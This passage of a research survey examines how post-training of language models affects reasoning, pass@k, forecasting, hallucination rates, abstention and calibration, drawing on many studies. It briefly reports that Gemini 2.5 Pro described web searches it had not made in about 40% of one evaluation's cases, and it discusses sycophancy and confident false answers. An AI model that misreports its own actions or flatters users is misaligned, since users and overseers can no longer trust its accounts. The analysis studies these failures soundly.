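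The effects of preference training depend heavily on what developers optimise for. Lambert quotes a note from the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Lambert says that several early alignment experiments had the same result, and that developers can push either DPO or RLHF far enough to seriously harm mathematics and coding in return for better chat scores. The Olmo 3 developers chose a final checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did better on chat benchmarks. Such choices affect published comparisons between training stages, because the score reported for a stage is that of the checkpoint the developers kept.

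RLVR has the most predictable effect because it rewards correctness on tasks much like the test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent improvements at both model sizes it compares, with scores rising along with the training reward. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of RLVR on three base models, training them on mathematics problems without SFT or preference training first. They gave each model the same prompt before and after training.

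| Model | Test | Base | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 19.3% |

SFT has changed the most since InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for it. The SFT stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning written by two other reasoning models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Preference training then used about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Millions of worked solutions can teach methods and facts that the base model lacked, which a preference between two of the model's own answers can hardly do. Findings from 2022 about how little SFT teaches may therefore not apply to recent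 models.

### Accuracy over one attempt and over many

Accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish a model that has learned to solve a problem from one that now finds a rare solution more often. A measure called pass@k helps to separate them. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Experimenters usually draw more than k answers and calculate what an average set of k would have given. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

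pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random set of k contains no correct answer.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and B on 0.1%. Its pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, for a pass@256 of more than 99%, while the trained model would solve B only about 23% of the time, for a pass@256 of 61%. Pass@1 measures how often the model succeeds, whereas pass@k at large k counts a problem almost fully even if the model solves it only occasionally.

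Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when k, the number of answers sampled per problem, is large. They concluded that current RLVR mostly makes a model more efficient at finding lines of reasoning it already had. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, drawing 512 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B before and after RLVR. The last column of the table shows a combination of the two models.

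| Attempts (k) | Base | RLVR | Base with a few RLVR choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

RLVR nearly doubled accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model matched the RLVR-trained model when each had 256 attempts. The same happened with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

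The ideal solution from the first section predicts otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) on every problem, so pass@k would rise at every k until it reached its ceiling. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every problem, and an adjustment that helps with one can make a correct answer to another less likely.

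At large k, a model is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model with more varied wrong answers has more chances to hit the right number by accident. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the RLVR model 8.0. Some of the base model's recovery could come from this difference, but only checking the reasoning behind correct answers would show whether it does.

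To produce the last column, Zhang and colleagues ran both models together and compared their most likely next tokens at each step. When these differed, they used the RLVR model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but in the main experiment, with 16 answers per problem, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90% of the gain from RLVR.

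At 256 attempts, the combination solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the RLVR model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It solved 5.9 points more than the base model, but the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. On the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, the combination solved 70.0%, the base model 63.7% and the RLVR model 63.0%. Mixing whole answers from the two models, with 92% from the RLVR model, solved only 61.5% of the full set, so the advantage comes from combining the models within an answer.

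The RLVR model had therefore learned choices that could help solve problems it rarely solved itself, and its own pass@256 understates the value of those choices. The experiment does not show that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could never have produced. The method used in the experiment is also impractical for generating answers because it runs two models for every token.

### Does fine-tuning teach only format?

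The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that post-training mainly selects a format. Its best-known support comes from *LIMA*, which turned a base model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. URIAL, a 2023 method, uses no fine-tuning and instead puts a few example answers in the base model's prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that such research has found that alignment changes only a small share of a model's tokens.

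Experiments with InstructGPT partly test whether fine-tuning taught only format. If it did, a prompt that demonstrated the format should close the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 such a prompt, the share of comparisons that InstructGPT won fell from 85% to 71%. The prompt supplied part of what training had added, but raters still clearly preferred InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also asked GPT-3 a question about a piece of code. It answered only about half the time, and one of its outputs was just a list of multiple-choice options. InstructGPT answered questions about code more reliably, although its answer in this example was not quite correct. At least part of the improvement therefore came from answering the question at all.

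Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly for RLVR by changing how the base model generates answers. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", so they forced the base model to do the same. This raised its accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, apparently because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

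The combined models solved some problems that the base model failed on all 16 attempts. In these successful answers, about 75% of the replaced tokens were ordinary content words, and less than 3% were openings and pauses such as "Wait". A small number of changed tokens is therefore weak evidence that training changed only the format. One different word early in a solution can alter everything that follows. The combined models' answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's.

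Another possibility is that RLVR only raises the probability of answers that the base model was already likely to give. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which strongly favours the likeliest ones. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RLVR on MATH-500, depending on the model, but brought no consistent benefit on the harder AIME problems. With long answers, the sampler often ended in repetition or without a final answer, so a better one might recover more.

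Lambert objects to the word "superficial." He argues that people dismiss RLHF as "just style" because they consider style unimportant and overlook how much well-executed RLHF raises evaluation scores. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, for example, ranked extremely high on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Observers attributed the ranking to the models' livelier, more succinct style. This is a good argument that users value style, but votes do not establish that the answers were more often correct or that the models knew more.

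The results suggest that the simple recipes mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. These recipes do more than teach format, since neither example prompts nor imitated phrases reproduce the full effect of training. None of these experiments tests whether SFT on millions of worked solutions from other models also mostly draws out existing abilities.

### A forecasting task on which larger models lose more

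Bai and colleagues found that larger models suffer less from RLHF. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that, in one kind of forecasting, post-training hurts larger models more. The study compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each model received the first 60 daily case counts of a simulated epidemic, all from the phase of rapid growth, and continued the series for up to 210 more steps. In the hidden part, a public-health intervention brought cases down. A control set of series grew linearly with no drop.

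Merrill and colleagues sampled ten continuations of each series and scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of a forecast with what happened. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single number the CRPS is the size of the error. The table shows the results 210 steps ahead, with 100 series of each kind.

| | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
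| Epidemics: median error, instruct ÷ base | 1.19 | 33.9 |
| Epidemics: series with at least ten times the error after post-training | 41% | 63% |
| Linear series: median error, instruct ÷ base | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Linear series: series with at least ten times the error after post-training | 0% | 0% |

At 70 billion parameters, post-training barely changed the median error but made some forecasts far worse. At 405 billion, it made the typical forecast far worse too. The damage grew with the length of the forecast, and at 16 steps neither size had ten times the error on any epidemic series. Across a wider set of models, the more capable ones extrapolated early growth more aggressively, which leads to large errors when growth stops. An accurate forecaster could not have known when growth would stop but should have allowed for the possibility.

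All four models received the history as bare numbers, without instructions or a chat template, because base models do not reliably follow the format the researchers used elsewhere. The missing instructions and template could put the instruct models at a disadvantage. But the larger instruct model matched its base version on the linear series with the same kind of prompt, so the prompt alone is unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy.

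Merrill and colleagues caution that the comparison does not cleanly attribute the effect to RLHF, because the instruct versions also went through instruction tuning, safety training and formatting work, and Meta has not released the intermediate checkpoints. They also do not claim that the effect would depend on model size in the same way if the models had to state their forecasts as a set of percentiles, as in the rest of the research.

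## Separating wrong answers from refusals and hedges

An accuracy score counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as the same failure, but a plausible falsehood may mislead a user who could otherwise have looked elsewhere. On a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56% of questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 55%. Their net scores, which subtract wrong answers from correct ones, were 16 and 33. The older model therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions and the newer one to about 22%, a large improvement that the accuracy scores don't show.

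### Sorting and labelling the answers

Sorting every response as correct, wrong or not attempted makes such changes visible. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions that adds a fourth label, for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, while "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, the response counts as not attempted.

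The "not attempted" label applies only when a response gives no answer, so "probably 28.0" is still wrong and "probably 24.8" is still correct. This stops a model from avoiding wrong labels by adding "probably" to everything, but it also means the labels don't show changes in how often the model hedges. Experimenters who care about hedging should record it separately.

Long answers are harder to label. If a single falsehood makes a response wrong, a biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is mostly invented. Counting the false claims is more informative. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends stating which outcomes count as failures and showing how severe they are. It also warns against mistaking a change in the raters or their instructions for a change in the model.

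Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from the labels:

- accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model can also have a good net score without being useful. One that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

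### Fewer unanswered questions and more plausible errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how tuning changes the mix of wrong answers, refusals and hedges. It covers 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience collaboration. For nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models, it compares base and tuned versions with the same size and pretraining.

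The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions and did practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Zhou and colleagues gave the models each item in 15 wordings at temperature 0 and collected about 4.2 million responses.

The researchers measured difficulty by a feature of each task that makes it harder for people, such as the number of letters in an anagram. In a first human study, participants estimated how likely people were to fail. The researchers used these estimates to score every item from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35. In a second study, participants judged whether the models' outputs were correct, wrong or avoidant, the researchers' term for outputs that do not answer the question.

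Tuned models were correct more often, and their results depended less on how the prompt was worded. But they also gave more wrong answers, because they left far fewer questions unanswered. GPT-4 left almost none unanswered. Models made more errors on harder questions without declining to answer correspondingly more often, and they still made errors on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which models made few errors and people checked the answers reliably.

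These results are weaker evidence that tuning makes a model less cautious. Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance any output that could not be read as an answer, and base models produced many such outputs, so much of the fall in avoidance may reflect models learning to answer questions at all. When tuned models did avoid a question, they were more likely than base models to say they did not know, although this pattern was inconsistent. Wrong answers also became more common in larger base models, so tuning was not the only cause. The change still matters to users, because they can recognise an irrelevant continuation more easily than a plausible error.

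The study did not include reasoning models or models that use external tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that small reasoning models said "I don't know" to factual questions much less often than instruction-tuned models of the same size, without a significant gain in accuracy. Larger reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's, were more accurate than the instruction-tuned model, both on questions it had answered and on those it had left unanswered. Answering more questions can therefore be an improvement if the model has enough factual knowledge.

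Wrong answers from newer models can still look convincing. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems with and without a misleading detail. The detail reduced the share of responses with sound reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9% but left the form of the responses intact. In about 40% of cases in one part of the evaluation in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro described web searches it had not made.

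### Truthfulness after each training stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) fine-tuned four base models (Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) using about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model on the preferred answers with SFT, then applied RLHF and DPO separately to the resulting model.

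| Measure | Test | Overall change | Where it mainly arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy fell by about a quarter | SFT |
| Stereotyping | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | Rose from under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Ethics | Failing to identify 983 wrongful acts as wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with RLHF and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, then RLHF or DPO |
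| Privacy | Revealing details the user asked to keep private | Leaks rose by about 12% | RLHF or DPO |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | No clear change | Small rise in SFT, then a fall |

The preferred answers used for SFT were written by another language model, and each was only the better of two. Li and colleagues found that 5.7% of them were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected answers. SFT trains a model to imitate all the preferred answers, including the toxic ones, while RLHF and DPO also use the rejected answers. This may explain why toxicity rose slightly after SFT and then fell after RLHF or DPO.

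The stereotyping and ethics results may both come from the models saying "yes" more often. Both tests asked yes-or-no questions. "Yes" always meant agreeing with a biased statement in the stereotyping test and was always the right answer in the ethics test, so a model that said it more often would look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in stereotyping to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Including harmless acts in the ethics test would have helped show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

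The truthfulness test offered four or five answers and had no category for "not attempted", so a response that repeated none of the options counted against accuracy, just like a wrong choice. Between 0% and 8.2% of the base models' responses repeated none of the options, but the paper gives no such figures for the tuned models. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore be due to formatting failures.

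InstructGPT had scored much higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but it was a much larger model, trained on different data and scored on written answers. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result.

### Why guessing pays

A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring helps hallucinations persist through post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

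"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some wrong answers to pretraining. A model can't infer an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday from other facts, so it has to have seen it in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its outputs are correct. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would predict text poorly.

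Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

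p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 25% chance on each of another 40. If it answers everything, it will average 67 correct and 33 wrong answers. If it declines the 40 harder questions, it will average 57 correct and 3 wrong.

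| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Expected score, answering everything | Expected score, declining the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 34 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −32 | 48 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, because whether a model should answer or abstain depends on it. Jackson and colleagues use a net score that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. But they instruct the model to answer only if it is confident, which could reasonably suggest a higher threshold.

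The argument is about how to maximise a test score, and it does not establish how much benchmarks have influenced any particular model. However, developers do use benchmarks to choose between checkpoints, and RLVR typically scores answers the same way benchmarks do. The low rate of "I don't know" in small reasoning models is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

### Training a model to make fewer false claims

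Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, penalizing wrong answers could make a model say "I don't know" more often. Suppose a model never answers a certain question correctly, and gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else leaves these shares unchanged, because both responses get 0. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers and β = 1, the share of "I don't know" rises to 83%.

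The same formula predicts that right-or-wrong rewards will never make wrong answers more common on a question used in training. If wrong answers become more common on other questions, a likely reason is that training a model to attempt questions it can solve also makes it attempt some that it can't.

The content of the training examples also affects how often a model gives wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later. They also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some false claims, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Training for goals other than factual accuracy can increase errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for a warmer tone raised the rate of wrong answers by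 7.43 percentage points on average.

Making a model more careful can also reduce the number of correct answers it gives. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested an instruction not to defer to a user's mistaken belief. With the instruction, answers changed from uncertain to wrong less often in five of six settings, by up to 18.2 percentage points. But in four settings, answers also changed from correct to uncertain more often, by up to 9.4 points. The paper tested a prompt, but fine-tuning can be checked the same way. Comparing each answer's label before and after fine-tuning shows whether errors fell because the model answered better or because it declined more questions, and how many correct answers were lost.

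### Hallucination and abstention in current models

By late 2026 the best models made far fewer factual errors on this kind of test than those of a year earlier. The table compares three models from the original paper with the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates.

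| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The highest net score rose from 4.8 to 67, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 gives about half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet its hallucination rate is more than twice as high. It fails to answer correctly much less often, but a larger share of its failures are wrong answers.

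A low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows little and usually declines to answer. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model with high accuracy can still give many wrong answers. When GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, Artificial Analysis ranked it only third on net score, and its score of 20 implies that it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly.

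Developers' reports show similar trade-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 may suit users who can check its answers, while Mythos 5 may be better for those who can't. Neither this comparison nor the leaderboard includes base models, so they cannot show how much post-training contributed to these differences.

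## Checking whether confidence still tracks correctness

A rule such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" works only if a model is right about 75% of the time when it is 75% confident. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Base models are often well calibrated. In most measurements, post-training makes models overconfident, even when it also makes them more accurate.

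### Three kinds of confidence

Token probability comes directly from the model's calculations. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the token "A", "B", "C" or "D". For longer answers, researchers usually multiply or average the probabilities of all the tokens.

Measuring agreement among samples requires asking the model the same question many times and grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris." If the largest group contains 35 of 50 answers, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%.

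Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high".

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. A claim that tuning harmed calibration therefore needs to specify the measure. Agreement and stated confidence can be measured from the model's text alone, so they also work for black-box models.

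### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups that each span 10 percentage points. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

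Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 questions.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.6 confidence | 50, of which 30 right | none |
| Answers at 0.9 confidence | 50, of which 45 right | none |
| Answers at 0.95 confidence | none | 100, of which 78 right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.17 |
| Errors among answers at 0.9 or above | 10% | 22% |

The base model's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is 0. The tuned model is right more often, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 17 points. If a user accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, switching to the tuned model would raise the error rate among those answers from 10% to 22%.

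A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. If the tuned model gave every answer a confidence of 0.78, its ECE would be 0, but the user couldn't tell which answers to check. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The base model in the example scores 0.70 and the tuned model 0.50. AUROC does not measure whether the confidence values are accurate, so it is best to report both AUROC and ECE.

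OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report has the best-known measurement of this kind. On a subset of MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's token probabilities was 0.007 before RLHF and 0.074 after. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3.

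### Why pretraining calibrates a model and rewards may not

Pretraining doesn't explicitly train a model to report its confidence, so it isn't obvious why base models should be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for semantic calibration, where confidence is measured by agreement among samples.

The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on this probability is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces that part to 0.673, its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining is likely to make such an easy improvement.

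They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. Experiments support the claim that pretraining finds these adjustments, but the proofs are only partial. To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a hard mathematics problem, where the answer depends on the working.

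Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step through GSM8K problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but a fair number of samples gave a different one.

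SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so in theory a model can remain calibrated after it. The theory doesn't predict this for DPO or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one model family at one size.

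A reward for correctness can cause overconfidence. For example, a model might answer a set of questions that each have two plausible answers, giving its top answer 70% of the time. If that answer is right on 70% of the questions, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its sampled answers are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). It would be right 70% of the time if it always gave its top answer. If nothing in the questions shows which top answers are wrong, the model therefore earns the most reward by being completely confident in answers that are wrong 30% of the time. The KL penalty limits this shift but may not prevent it. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal result of RLHF raises the top answer's share from 70% to 99%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue similarly in *Know When You're Wrong* that repeated updates keep adding probability to answers with even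 a slight advantage.

### Confident errors after tuning

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of confident errors. It tested five pairs of base and tuned models at temperature 0 on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted wrong answers with a value of 0.95 or more as confident errors.

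| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Part of the increase is because the tuned models gave two to four times as many answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, including many more correct ones. For a user who accepts only such answers, the share that are wrong matters more than the number. That share was 3% to 4% for the base models, as expected of a calibrated model, and 10% to 26% for the tuned ones. This three- to tenfold increase is smaller than the headline figures but still serious.

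The results are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in every pair. In a breakdown of the two question sets, which leaves out Mistral Nemo, tuning raises accuracy by 9 to 15 points for every model. In another test, confident errors from Qwen3-8B rise from 92 to 924, a factor of 10 instead of 35. Confident errors increase in all these results, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

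The software marked an answer correct if it contained any listed name for the right answer. This could wrongly reject a correct answer that used an unlisted name, so two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors, and 493 were real. String-matching mistakes therefore explain few of the confident errors. The annotators didn't check accepted answers, so their results don't show how often the software accepted a wrong answer because it mentioned the right name.

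The way the researchers averaged token probabilities is a more serious problem. In most answers to factual questions, only one or two tokens carry the fact, and the rest may be easy to predict. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.6, followed by nine tokens that are almost certain. The geometric mean is then about 0.95, the tenth root of 0.6, so the answer counts as highly confident although the model was only 60% sure of the name. Longer answers can also lower the average if their wording is hard to predict. An SFT version of Mistral-7B that answered in full sentences made 13 confident errors, while its base model made 186.

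Results from Tülu 3, a series of checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 8B, mostly avoid this problem because the average answer was about three tokens long at every stage.

| Stage | Answers at 0.95 or above | Share of those that were wrong | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 4% | 63 |
| SFT | 14.4% | 8% | 258 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 12% | 621 |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 13% | 852 |

Overconfidence therefore grew even when answers stayed short. SFT had a larger effect than the theory of semantic calibration might suggest, but this doesn't directly contradict the theory, which covers only questions like those in the training data and defines confidence as agreement among samples. Final-stage RLVR added 231 confident errors, but it also added many confident correct answers, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose by only about 2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that RLVR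 itself harms calibration much, at least in a model already trained with DPO.

All of these models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The results may not apply to frontier models, which answer far more of the questions correctly and were trained differently.

### The chat format and a model's own answers

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, which could itself make them more confident. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three tuned models a prompt without the chat format.

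| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But switching to the bare prompt removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These reductions are evidence against Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. The bare prompt also left out the two worked examples and the instruction to give only a name, both of which the base models had received, so the test changed more than the chat format.

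A cleaner test comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used six pairs of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, so each answer was a single token and its length could not affect the result. The tuned models received the questions twice, once with the base model's prompt and once in their own chat format. These are the averages for the six pairs:

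| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, same prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Here, more than 80% of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) remains when the base and tuned models get the same prompt, so most of it comes from tuning. The increase varied widely between models. In the chat format, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.109, about twice that of its base version, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

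Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a tuned model is more confident in an answer when it appears to be the model's own. They placed each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers in the assistant's part, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a model that deferred to the user should be more confident in the user's answers.

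The four options are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The models were overconfident in both cases.

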